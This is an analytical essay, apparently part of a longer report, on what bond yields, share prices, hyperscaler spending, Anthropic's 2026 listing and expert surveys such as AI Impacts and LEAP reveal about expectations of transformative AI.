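Because a new model can disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi sorted releases by how the Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI changed. They called a release "faster" if the median date moved closer over the 15 trading days on either side of it, and "slower" if the date moved further away. Seventeen releases were faster and 13 were slower, and the falls in yields were concentrated among the faster ones.

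A better test ranks the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and again by how far yields moved, because a low p-value in one group and a high one in the other don't prove that the groups differ. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.61 for 10-year inflation-protected bonds, and the corrected p-value across all maturities was 0.003. The more a release brought the expected date forward, the more yields tended to fall. Over the 30-day window the link was much weaker, with a corrected p-value of 0.441.

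The result for faster releases survived several checks:

- Dropping any one date changed little. This matters because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and upset the bond market. Without certain pairs or trios of dates, the fall remained but was no longer statistically significant.
- Controlling for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news left a significant fall at longer maturities.
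- Drawing placebo dates only from Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports, Treasury auctions or technology conferences also left a significant fall at long maturities.
- The fall appeared in 2023, 2024 and 2025 taken separately, though less precisely.

If good news lowers yields, bad news should raise them, but it did not. The authors suspect that the slower releases were not really bad news. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around faster releases and 0.5 points around slower ones. Nearly all of this movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast has been above 95% since then and has had little room to rise.

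### Pessimism about growth, or something else?

The first version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), posted in July 2025, reported a much simpler result: yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points around 15 release events from 2023 and 2024. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that recent releases "may have fueled pessimism about the direction of these effects". MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI* presented this to a wider audience as a possible sign that investors doubt AI will do much for American living standards.

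The 2026 version still includes this reading but no longer relies on it. In the standard model, where one typical household owns everything and prices every asset, lower yields mean that the household expects slower growth, sees less chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance), or is less certain about growth. Andrews and Farboodi could largely rule out greater uncertainty about growth. Such uncertainty compounds over time, so a change in it would affect interest rates for distant years more than for near ones, but they found that rates for years 11 to 20 fell by roughly the same amount.

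If growth expectations explain the whole fall in yields, the average release cut expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. If the odds of an extreme outcome explain it all, the average release cut the annual odds by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, the cuts add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points, respectively.

The second total is hard to believe. A yearly probability can fall by 2.93 points only if it started at least that high, and a 2.93% yearly chance adds up to about 59% over 30 years. Before most investors had heard of ChatGPT, they would have had to consider extinction or abundance within 30 years more likely than not. The first total is almost as hard to believe, because it would remove most of a normal 2% growth rate while stock prices were rising sharply.

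The bond data also suggest that changing odds of an extreme outcome don't fully explain the movement in yields. An ordinary Treasury and an inflation-protected one that mature on the same day would both be worthless after extinction, so a change in the probability of extinction would not affect the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, ordinary Treasuries with maturities of nine years or longer became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones, though the change was only marginally significant.

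Other explanations for falling yields are consistent with investors being optimistic about AI. In a 2026 model by the economist Ricardo Caballero, the gains from an AI boom go to wealthy households, whose extra saving pushes interest rates down. Most people could still expect to consume more, whereas the households that price safe bonds in Maresca's model do not.

In The Two Cents, Kung, Lustig and Paron link growth to bond yields through the government's budget. They use Congressional Budget Office estimates that if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade, tax revenue would fall by $572 billion, but mandatory spending, on programs such as Social Security, would fall by only $43 billion. Faster growth would have the opposite effect, leaving the government far more money to repay its debts. They calculate that 0.1 points of extra growth would make the debt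 worth $1.3 trillion more and, if investors fully priced it in, lower nominal yields by about 70 basis points.

Kung and his co-authors report that the 10-year yield fell by an average of 9 basis points over 15 days around each of 17 releases. If 70 basis points correspond to 0.1 points of growth, investors would have to expect about 0.013 points of extra annual growth per release, or 0.22 points for all 17, to explain the fall. (Elsewhere the post gives 101 basis points for the same scenario, which would make the total 0.15.) An extra 0.2 points of growth a year would be welcome, but it is far from transformative.

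Andrews and Farboodi tested the budget explanation against other prices. If AI news made the government a safer borrower, insurance against a U.S. default should have become cheaper, but its price mostly did not move. The gap between corporate and Treasury yields should also have widened, but it did not do so around faster releases. Neither test is decisive. A government that borrows in its own currency can let inflation shrink its debts without defaulting, and default insurance doesn't cover that. But inflation-protected bonds don't carry that risk, and their yields fell as well. AI news may also have made companies safer, which would hide any change in the yield gap.

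### Open models and closed models

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download and run the model. The four companies in the main study mostly keep theirs secret. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the analysis with releases from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others, covering 23 open-weight and 24 closed models in total.

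Yields showed the familiar fall around closed model releases. The 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower 15 trading days after a release than 15 days before it. Around open model releases, it rose by 11 to 15 basis points. Yields on inflation-protected bonds moved about half as much. When Björkegren pooled all 47 models, the rise and fall roughly canceled out.

This split makes it harder to read yields as a response to AI progress in general, because open and closed models are similar technology and Metaculus forecasts of general AI shifted about equally around both. Björkegren checked other possible explanations, such as model quality, distance from the best model of the day and, among open models, whether the developer was Chinese. None consistently explained the split. Investors may think that open models spread the gains more widely, or that they lead more companies to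 borrow and build their own systems, which would push rates up. Alternatively, open releases may have coincided with unrelated rises in yields.

The rise in yields around open releases is the less well-supported half of the finding. When Björkegren used median changes instead of a regression, most of the rise was within the range that random dates produce. Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose flagship models were open, and still found a fall in yields around faster releases, though it was less statistically significant.

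According to Björkegren, the 2025 estimates implied that AI releases in 2023 and 2024 had lowered long-term yields by a combined 1.5 percentage points. But when open releases are included, the total effect is hard to distinguish from zero.

### Three-day windows and the natural rate

Christensen and Rudebusch asked why the long-run real rate, also called the natural rate, had risen by about one percentage point since 2020. This rate can't be observed directly, so they made daily estimates of it with four models of the Treasury market. Each model is designed to separate the short-term rates investors expect in five to ten years from the extra return they demand for holding long bonds.

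They then added up the changes in three-day windows around 26 AI releases. The four estimates fell by totals of 23 to 35 basis points, spread fairly evenly across the releases. Three of the four totals were statistically significant, two of them only at the looser 10% level. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise in the natural rate, and the estimates also fell around Federal Reserve meetings. Much of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, partly before ChatGPT was released.

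Christensen and Rudebusch criticize the earlier study's long windows because unrelated economic news can contaminate results over 31 or 61 trading days, and controls may not remove all of it. They argue that investors with money at stake have a strong incentive to work out quickly what a new model means. Andrews and Farboodi counter that information leaks early, and their charts show yields falling well before release day, a decline the short windows would miss. In the short windows, the 10-year yield fell by about four basis points per release, compared with more than ten at some maturities in the earlier study.

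Because the two designs have opposite weaknesses, their agreement on the direction is the best evidence that the fall is real. But their results are not independent, since both designs use nearly the same list of model releases. Christensen and Rudebusch corrected one date, moving Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from January 2025 back to December 2024.

Over the same three-day windows, yields for the nearer future also fell. The inflation-adjusted yield for the period five to ten years ahead dropped by about 63 basis points. By the models' estimates, only a third to just over half of that drop came from lower expected interest rates, and the rest came from a smaller premium for holding long bonds.

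### The rise of 2026

None of these studies includes a release after December 2025, and long yields rose in 2026. Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.234%* (2026) reports that the 30-year yield had a low of 4.632% on 27 February and a high of 5.664% on 5 October. By 25 November it had fallen to 5.234%, about 0.4 percentage points above its level at the start of the year.

Part of the rise was compensation for inflation. The 30-year real yield rose by about 0.4 percentage points between December 2025 and late September, roughly half as much as the ordinary yield had risen by its October peak. The split is approximate because the dates don't match exactly.

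Many investors attributed much of the rest to borrowing by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers. In June, Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) quoted a fund manager who put the hyperscalers' capital spending at $750 billion to $850 billion a year. In September, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, partly blamed the hyperscalers for higher rates, saying "The competition for capital is real." This is consistent with his view that AI will let the Fed keep its overnight rate lower, because the hyperscalers mostly compete for long-term money.

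That competition can raise Treasury yields even if nobody changes their mind about AI. Only some investors, mainly insurers and pension funds, want to take on much of the interest-rate risk of long bonds. If companies sell more long bonds, those investors need a higher yield to hold them all. Baird-Remba (2026) reported in *Will hyperscaler debt send Treasury yields up the wall?* that insurers and pension funds have been turning to the technology companies' debt. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, list two less visible ways data centers can have the same effect. Borrowers may swap floating-rate private loans into fixed rates, and AI companies may crowd banks and other financial firms out of the bond market.

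AMRO, an economic research body for Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea, studied 14 bond sales by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle between January 2023 and October 2026 (Newsroom America, *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds*, 2026). On days when one of these companies announced a sale, the 10-year Treasury yield rose by 3.8 basis points more than on other days. A higher premium for holding long bonds accounted for 2.5 basis points of that, and expected short-term rates did not change significantly. The five companies borrowed about $160 billion in dollars in the first three quarters of 2026, a fifth of what the Treasury raised in bonds of 10 years or longer.

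If none of these effects faded, 14 announcements at 3.8 basis points each would have added about 0.5 percentage points to the 10-year yield since the start of 2023. The companies sold some of those bonds before 2026, so the announcements can account for only part of this year's rise. AMRO's economists think the true effect could be larger, because investors often expect big sales before companies announce them.

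Some analysts doubt that AI debt competes so directly with government debt. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) argues that AI debt affects Treasury yields most when investors see the two kinds of debt as close substitutes. Since the fall of 2025, the extra yield on many hyperscaler bonds has risen toward what ordinary corporate borrowers pay, so these bonds have become less like Treasuries. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026) relays an argument from the *Financial Times* blog Alphaville that the Treasury market is still growing faster than the corporate bond market, and that AI borrowing is not the main cause of higher Treasury yields.

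Ma (2026), in *AI hyperscalers are 'reverse crowding' the Treasury*, describes the opposite view, that private companies now crowd out the government. On deficits, Lustig (2026), in *America's Risky Debt*, argues that Treasuries sell off on bad news about the budget and that investors no longer pay as much for their safety. It is still unclear how much of the rise in yields comes from borrowing, deficits and inflation. AMRO's figures are the most specific estimate for any of the three, but they leave room for large contributions from the other two.

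### What a forecaster can learn from yields

If the 10-year yield falls by 10 basis points after a new AI model comes out, the standard economic model implies that investors have become less hopeful about growth or less worried about extinction. Models with richer savers or safer government debt imply that investors have become more hopeful. A forecaster who finds both explanations equally plausible should not change any forecast date because of the fall.

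The fall in yields is informative if the forecaster already knows from another source whether the release was impressive. Yields fell most around releases that Metaculus forecasters took as good news, which counts against the simple rule that good AI news raises rates. This is also a reason to trust the rule less when interpreting the level of yields, so a moderate long-term yield is weaker evidence than it first seemed that investors don't expect an AI boom.

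None of the proposed explanations weakens the argument about extinction, so moderate yields still suggest that bond investors do not expect it soon.

Small movements in bond yields are nearly useless as signals of AI progress. By the formula for a payoff that AI might make worthless, a 5% chance of that happening within ten years would add about 0.5 percentage points to the 10-year yield. The AMRO estimates imply that a few years of bond sales could add the same amount. Forecasters should therefore look at estimates that strip out the premium for holding long bonds, such as Christensen and Rudebusch's, before treating a rise as evidence about AI. Even those estimates differ from one another by about a percentage point.

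The 2026 rise in bond yields is better evidence of how much technology companies are spending than of when AI will transform the economy. That spending reflects the companies' expectations of AI, but forecasters can infer those expectations more directly from the companies' investment plans, because yields also reflect inflation and the federal deficit.

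## How well do share prices foretell the effects of a new technology?

A share is a claim on one company's profits, which can be far larger or smaller than the effect of its technology on the economy. This limits what the share prices of AI companies can show about AI's economic effects, even though they look like a cleaner signal than bond yields, which respond to everything that savers and borrowers do.

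### What a share price measures

A share is worth the cash its owners expect to receive from it, discounted for delay and risk. Investors who can earn 5% on a government bond want more from a risky company, and the yearly return they require is called the discount rate. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar expected in ten years is worth about 39 cents today.

Reverse valuation runs this calculation backward, from the price to the profits that would justify it. Take a firm worth $1 trillion that will pay its shareholders nothing for ten years. To return 10% a year, it has to be worth 1.1¹⁰ times as much at the end, or about $2.6 trillion. If investors then pay 20 times yearly earnings, a common price for a large, mature company, the firm must be making about $130 billion a year. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

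| Yearly return required | Profit needed at 15 times earnings | At 20 times | At 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | $144 billion | $108 billion | $72 billion |
| 10% | $173 billion | $130 billion | $86 billion |
| 12% | $207 billion | $155 billion | $104 billion |

Each figure is also an average over possible futures. If investors think the firm has an even chance of ending up worthless, it must make about $260 billion a year in the other futures to justify the same price. The price alone therefore doesn't show whether investors expect a solid success or are betting on a less likely but larger one.

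The profits from a technology can also differ widely from its effect on the economy. If ten companies sell equally good AI, competition drives down the price and customers keep most of the benefit, so the economy could gain enormously while the companies' shares fall. Conversely, software that only moves advertising money from one company to another could make its owners rich while leaving the economy about the same size.

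### Railways and the internet

British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, but by 1850 they had lost about two-thirds of their peak value. Between 1843 and 1850 the network grew from about 2,000 miles to 6,000, and passenger numbers also roughly tripled. Investors were right that railways would change the country, but Parliament approved so many lines, some competing for the same traffic, that profits per mile disappointed.

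The internet boom went much the same way. The Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and did not regain its peak until 2015. Internet use kept growing throughout, from about 400 million people in 2000 to more than 600 million in 2002 and around three billion in 2015. Amazon's shares lost over 90% of their value between late 1999 and the autumn of 2001, while its yearly sales rose from $1.6 billion to $3.1 billion.

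Cisco, which made much of the equipment that the internet ran on, is harder to explain away because it was already very profitable. Its revenue tripled in the 25 years after its shares peaked in March 2000, but the shares only returned to that price in December 2025. Investors who bought at the peak were right about the internet but, dividends aside, did not break even until then.

In both booms, investors backed a technology that turned out to matter but badly overestimated what its makers would earn. Two famous cases are a poor sample, though, because people remember booms in technologies that later succeeded.

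### Can a boom and bust be rational?

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which sensible investors produce the booms and busts in technology shares that most accounts blame on mania. In the model, nobody knows at first how productive the new technology will be, so firms try it on a small scale. Because its failure would hurt only those firms, investors can protect themselves by owning other shares as well. They therefore accept a modest return, which keeps prices high.

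If the trials go well, the rest of the economy prepares to adopt the technology. Everyone's wealth then depends on the same uncertain technology, so holding other shares no longer protects investors, and they demand a higher return. Good news about productivity raises share prices for a while, but the higher discount rate eventually outweighs it, and prices fall while the technology is succeeding.

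The investors in this model never expect the fall. A typical new technology stays small, and its shares earn a fair return on average. A boom and bust occurs only in the rare cases that historians later call revolutions, so the bubble looks predictable in hindsight even though nobody could have predicted it at the time.

Pástor and Veronesi found support for their theory in two periods. Between 1997 and 2002, the Nasdaq's volatility tripled and its beta, a measure of how strongly an index moves with the whole market, doubled. U.S. productivity growth sped up soon afterward. American railroad shares fell further than other shares through 1857, shortly after railroads began to spread west of the Mississippi.

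If this account is right, a slump in AI shares could mean that wide adoption is close. But Gutierrez and Ready (2026), in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, dispute its central calculation. The bubble appears in the simplified version of the model, which fixes the date of the adoption decision in advance. Pástor and Veronesi reported that letting firms choose the date made little difference. Gutierrez and Ready say that the bubble then disappears under the original settings. They also found no sign in the dot-com data of the one pattern that only this mechanism would leave.

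The two papers can't both be right about the model, and the newer one was written to check this step. I would not rely on the older result to treat a fall in AI shares as a hint of coming adoption.

 The warning about hindsight holds either way, because it doesn't depend on why prices fall.

### What usually follows a steep rise

A fairer test counts every boom, including those that did not end in a crash. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017; published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2019) searched U.S. data for every industry whose shares had at least doubled within two years and beaten the market by 100 percentage points, and found 40 cases since 1928. The title refers to the economist Eugene Fama, who doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts.

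Fama was right on average, since these industries returned about zero over the next two years, no worse than the market. But hardly any of them had a return close to that average. Twenty-one crashed, meaning that their shares fell by at least 40% from some point within the two years. Those 21 returned −42% on average over the two years, while the other 19 gained an average of 46%.

The chance of a crash rose with the size of the boom. An industry had a 14% chance of a crash in any two-year period. The chance was 20% after a 50% rise in share prices, 53% after a 100% rise and 80% after a 150% rise, though only 15 cases rose that far. The pattern was similar in 31 other countries, where crashes followed 53 of 107 doublings.

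The timing of crashes was much harder to predict. In the cases that crashed, shares first rose another 30% on average and peaked about six months after qualifying as a boom. Rising prices tend to keep rising for a while, a pattern called momentum, so a higher price this month may reflect last month's rise more than any news about the technology.

The industries that crashed include automobiles and electrical equipment in the late 1920s and computer software around 2000. Those technologies all went on to transform daily life, so a crash is weak evidence about whether a technology will matter. In the U.S. data, sales growth did not help predict which booms would crash. Rising volatility, heavy issuance of new shares and an unusually abrupt climb in prices were better warning signs. The 40 cases are not all independent, because booms come in clusters, and four of the cases were parts of the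 dot-com boom.

### How far analysts underestimated Nvidia

Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models, and dozens of professional analysts publish forecasts of its revenue. Those forecasts were too low three years in a row. The table compares the forecasts with the "same trend" rule, which here repeats the previous year's percentage growth.

| Fiscal year ending in January | Analysts, about a year ahead | Same growth as the previous year | Actual revenue |
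|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about $30 billion | $27 billion | $60.9 billion |
| 2025 | about $90 billion | $138 billion | $130.5 billion |
| 2026 | just under $200 billion | $280 billion | $215.9 billion |

Nvidia's revenue was double the analysts' forecast in the first year, about 45% above it in the second and about 10% above it in the third. The simple rule did far better than the analysts in the second year and worse in the other two. Neither predicted the 2023 jump, since Nvidia's flat sales the year before gave no sign of it.

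Investors did not foresee the demand either. Nvidia's shares more than tripled during 2023, which could not have happened if the January price had already reflected it. However, people choose Nvidia as an example with hindsight, and a fair record would also include companies that analysts overrated. Still, the case shows that bank analysts who study a company closely can fail to foresee its revenue doubling within the year.

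### What AI spending implies about growth

Companies' own investment is another signal of expectations. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, asked how productive AI would have to be to justify what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle are spending. The five companies' capital expenditure rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. It is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026, and the Wachters estimate $1.09 trillion for 2027.

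The calculation is short. AI equipment wears out or goes out of date at about 25% a year, so yearly spending of $155 billion was enough to maintain a stock of $620 billion. In the model, the best size for that stock rises in proportion to the productivity of AI. Suppose productivity jumps by a factor of X. Over four years the companies must replace a quarter of the old stock, enlarge it from 620 to 620X, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock three times:

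155 + 620(X − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × 620X = 2,452

The right-hand side is their total spending from 2024 to 2027, in billions of dollars. The solution is X ≈ 2.7. The 2027 figure is uncertain, but if spending stayed at its 2026 level, X would still be about 2.4.

A 2.7-fold jump in one small sector adds about 5% to U.S. output by 2030. To allow for further breakthroughs, the Wachters then assumed a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030.

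| Scenario | Further jumps | Probability | Extra output by 2030 | AI's share of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 39% |

The probability-weighted average of the scenarios is about 26%. Only the first 5.4% comes from the spending data, and the rest comes from the 50% probabilities, which the Wachters chose to express the greatest uncertainty. So the spending alone implies about 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year. That is several times what economists get by adding up the tasks that AI can do (Daron Acemoglu's estimate is 0.7% over ten years), but far below the 30% a year that Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI.

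Even the 5.4% measures what managers believe, and managers can all be wrong at once, as they were about fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s. Telecommunications investment peaked then at about 1.5% of U.S. output, and AI investment is forecast to be 2.4% in 2026. The Wachters also point out that companies racing for a single prize will each build as if they were going to win it, so together they spend more than the prize is worth. But a company protecting a monopoly would build less than its beliefs justify, which would make the estimate too low.

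For the years after 2030, the Wachters applied reverse valuation to the whole stock market. Shares in the S&P 500 paid dividends of about 1% of their price in May 2026. If investors require a return of nearly 8%, made up of a 2.7% real bond yield and an assumed 5% risk premium, dividends have to grow by about 7% a year. The Wachters attribute that growth to further AI jumps, which would need a probability of about 4% a year. This step is weaker than the first, partly because nobody can observe the risk premium directly, and a premium of 3% would lower the required probability to under 3% a year. Share buybacks also raise the dividend on each remaining share without any growth in the economy.

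### Private valuations and Anthropic's listing

Until AI developers go public, they have a price only when they raise money, and that price can go out of date quickly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*, Anthropic's annualized revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $4 billion in July 2025 and had passed $9 billion by January 2026. Its valuation in December was $183 billion, set in a September funding round (Fortune, 2026). That valuation was about 46 times July's revenue and 20 times January's, so the multiple depends heavily on which month's revenue is used.

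According to PitchBook (2026), a new round in the spring of 2026 valued the company at $965 billion, again about 20 times its annualized revenue, which was then $47 billion. Measured against January's revenue, the fivefold rise in the valuation had only caught up with sales, so it does not by itself show a dramatic change in what investors expected of AI.

In *The Anthropic IPO Arrives* (2026), Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, argues that investors deliberately price AI developers on figures such as annualized revenue rather than on the cash these companies will eventually produce. If he is right, a forecaster who already knows a developer's revenue learns little more from its valuation.

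Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 gave one of the leading developers a public share price for the first time. The company had expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026) but sold them for $83, which valued it at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 and reached $114.99 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). They closed at just over $97, on a day when U.S. indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026).

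Under the earlier example's assumptions, the offer price requires a profit of about $195 billion a year by 2036, the day's high about $270 billion, and the close about $228 billion. No news about AI that day could explain a swing of $75 billion in a forecast for 2036. Only about 5% of the company was for sale, and opinions differed widely about how profitable it would become.

Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11% (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). At that pace it would earn about $7 billion a year before interest and tax. If 30% of its revenue eventually becomes profit, which is a generous assumption, earning $195 billion would require $650 billion of revenue, or growth of about 25% a year for a decade. That would be extraordinary for a company of its size, but much slower than Anthropic's recent growth,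 as its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter alone.

How much Anthropic is worth depends heavily on how it does in the next year or two. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the return to a buyer at a $2 trillion valuation if Anthropic's later growth matched Alphabet's best decade. If next year's revenue is about $82 billion, the buyer earns 2.2% to 4.5% a year, less than a Treasury bond pays. If it is about $193 billion, the buyer earns 11.4% to 13.9%. Anthropic's short record is consistent with either. Ludovic Phalippou, a finance professor at Oxford, gives up on such calculations. In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?* (2026), he writes that the inputs matter far more than the mathematics, and he doubts that anyone can say what the industry will look like in five years.

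Shareholders may not receive all the profits. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its founders also hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A buyer who takes this seriously will pay less for the shares, given the same forecast of AI.

### Discount rates and extreme outcomes

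A change in the discount rate can move share prices a lot even if profit forecasts stay the same. In the Wachters' model, the AI boom makes shares riskier, which raises the extra return investors demand for holding them by about three percentage points. The firm in the first example, still expected to be worth $2.6 trillion in ten years, would sell for about $760 billion at a required return of 13%, compared with $1 trillion at 10%. An observer who kept using 10% would wrongly conclude that investors had cut their profit forecast by a quarter.

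Share prices give little weight to the outcomes that matter most to people who worry about transformative AI. Suppose a firm has a 2% chance of being worth $50 trillion in ten years. In a simple average, that chance adds $1 trillion to the firm's expected value. But a firm is likely to be worth that much only in a far richer world. If people are ten times richer and risk aversion is 1, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to them. Investors will then count the $50 trillion as $5 trillion, so the chance adds only $0.1 trillion.

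A risk of human extinction would also be hard to detect in share prices. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would lower a firm's share price by about 10% if nothing else changed, and technology shares often move that much in a month.

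## What distorts surveys of AI practitioners and the public?

Researchers can ask people about outcomes that share prices barely reflect, such as human extinction. But small changes to a question can move a forecast by decades, and the people who reply may think differently from those who don't.

### The main surveys of experts

The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series of surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 machine-learning researchers contacted in 2016 replied. AI Impacts asked largely the same questions in 2022 and in October 2023, when it expanded the pool from researchers published at two venues to those published at six. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies to the 2023 survey. Respondents estimated when AI would be able to do various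 tasks, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems, when it would outdo people at everything, and how good or bad that would be. Each person received a random selection of questions, so only about 250 people gave dates for any one task.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed researchers for its 2025 panel on the future of AI research and received 475 replies, about two-thirds from academics. Its best-known result is that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This result doesn't show when respondents expected AGI to arrive. A researcher who expected a new method to produce it in 2029 would have answered "unlikely", and so would one who expected it in 2150.

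The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and asks for new forecasts every month, many of them on questions that official statistics or test results will settle. For example, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) forecast that AI will assist with 18% of U.S. work hours by 2030.

| Survey | People asked | Replies |
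|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 352 (21%) |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | Half of the authors at the same two conferences | About 700 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 (15%) |
| AAAI, 2025 | AI researchers | 475 |
| LEAP, since 2025 | Chosen specialists in computer science, industry, economics and policy | 339 experts, plus 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public |

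### Every task or every occupation

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,714 respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked 774 respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. In both questions, it told respondents to consider only feasibility, not adoption.

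In all three surveys, the forecast dates for machines beating people at every task and for machines being able to take over every occupation were more than 60 years apart. The dates should be close together, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that beat people at every task should also be able to take over every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
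|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why people gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named one of the last jobs that machines would take over. Thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further off. Some people may also have thought of physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or considered adoption despite instructions not to.

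The dates 2047 and 2116 come from the same survey. Whatever caused the gap, researchers with settled views about when machines will outperform people would not have given such different answers, so neither date deserves much confidence on its own.

The survey's questions about human extinction show a similar inconsistency. One group estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5%. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI. That chance should be lower, because loss of control is only one of the ways it could happen, but their median answer was 10%.

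Respondents with less expertise can be far more inconsistent. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers first gave them the odds of some rare events.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts also tested a subtler difference in wording. It asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. It asked the other half how likely the milestone was to be feasible within fixed periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence.

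People who named years put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040. People who gave probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups with equal weight, because Grace and colleagues have no evidence that either wording is more accurate. The earlier AI Impacts surveys showed the same pattern. (*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), on a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, also used both wordings, but with a lower bar: machines that beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.)

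The date a survey reports also depends on how analysts combine thousands of answers. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averages the curves. If three people give a 10%, 20% and 90% chance of a milestone by some year, one confident person pulls the average up to 40%, twice the median. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, an analyst who reworked the data found that the shape of the fitted curve hardly mattered, but switching from averages to medians had a large effect. The analyst had very little confidence that the switch was an improvement.

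Changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates themselves, because AI Impacts kept the wording almost the same. In 2022 the combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence 37 years away. A year later even the more cautious wording gave 34 years, so the forecast had moved closer under either wording, after barely changing in the previous six years.

### Predicting what the panel will say

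LEAP's designers wanted questions they could score later, and this led to a mistake in their first report. They described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. They asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

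On average, experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose the rapid scenario. The report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, but a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose an expert thinks that 90% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if progress were slower. An answer of 23% then implies a chance of only about 4%, because 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%. If the expert thinks the panel would be less likely to choose "rapid" in either case, with shares of 70% and 5%, the same answer implies a chance of about 28%.

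Readers noticed the error in November 2025, and the institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But the correction can't fix the answers, because some are probably vote shares and others probabilities, and nobody can tell which are which. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted misreading it.

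The range of options may also have influenced respondents. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could load a dishwasher in some modern homes, so anyone who expected less progress still had to divide their votes among three scenarios that all assumed more.

The institute replied that nobody could objectively score a direct question about the speed of progress, since people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true. It also said that the report's main findings rested on several other pieces of evidence. Both points are fair. The simplest remedy is to ask each expert for a probability as well as a prediction of the vote. The panel's forecast date for AGI has a milder form of the problem, because it also depends on a future vote.

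### Who replies, and what they have at stake

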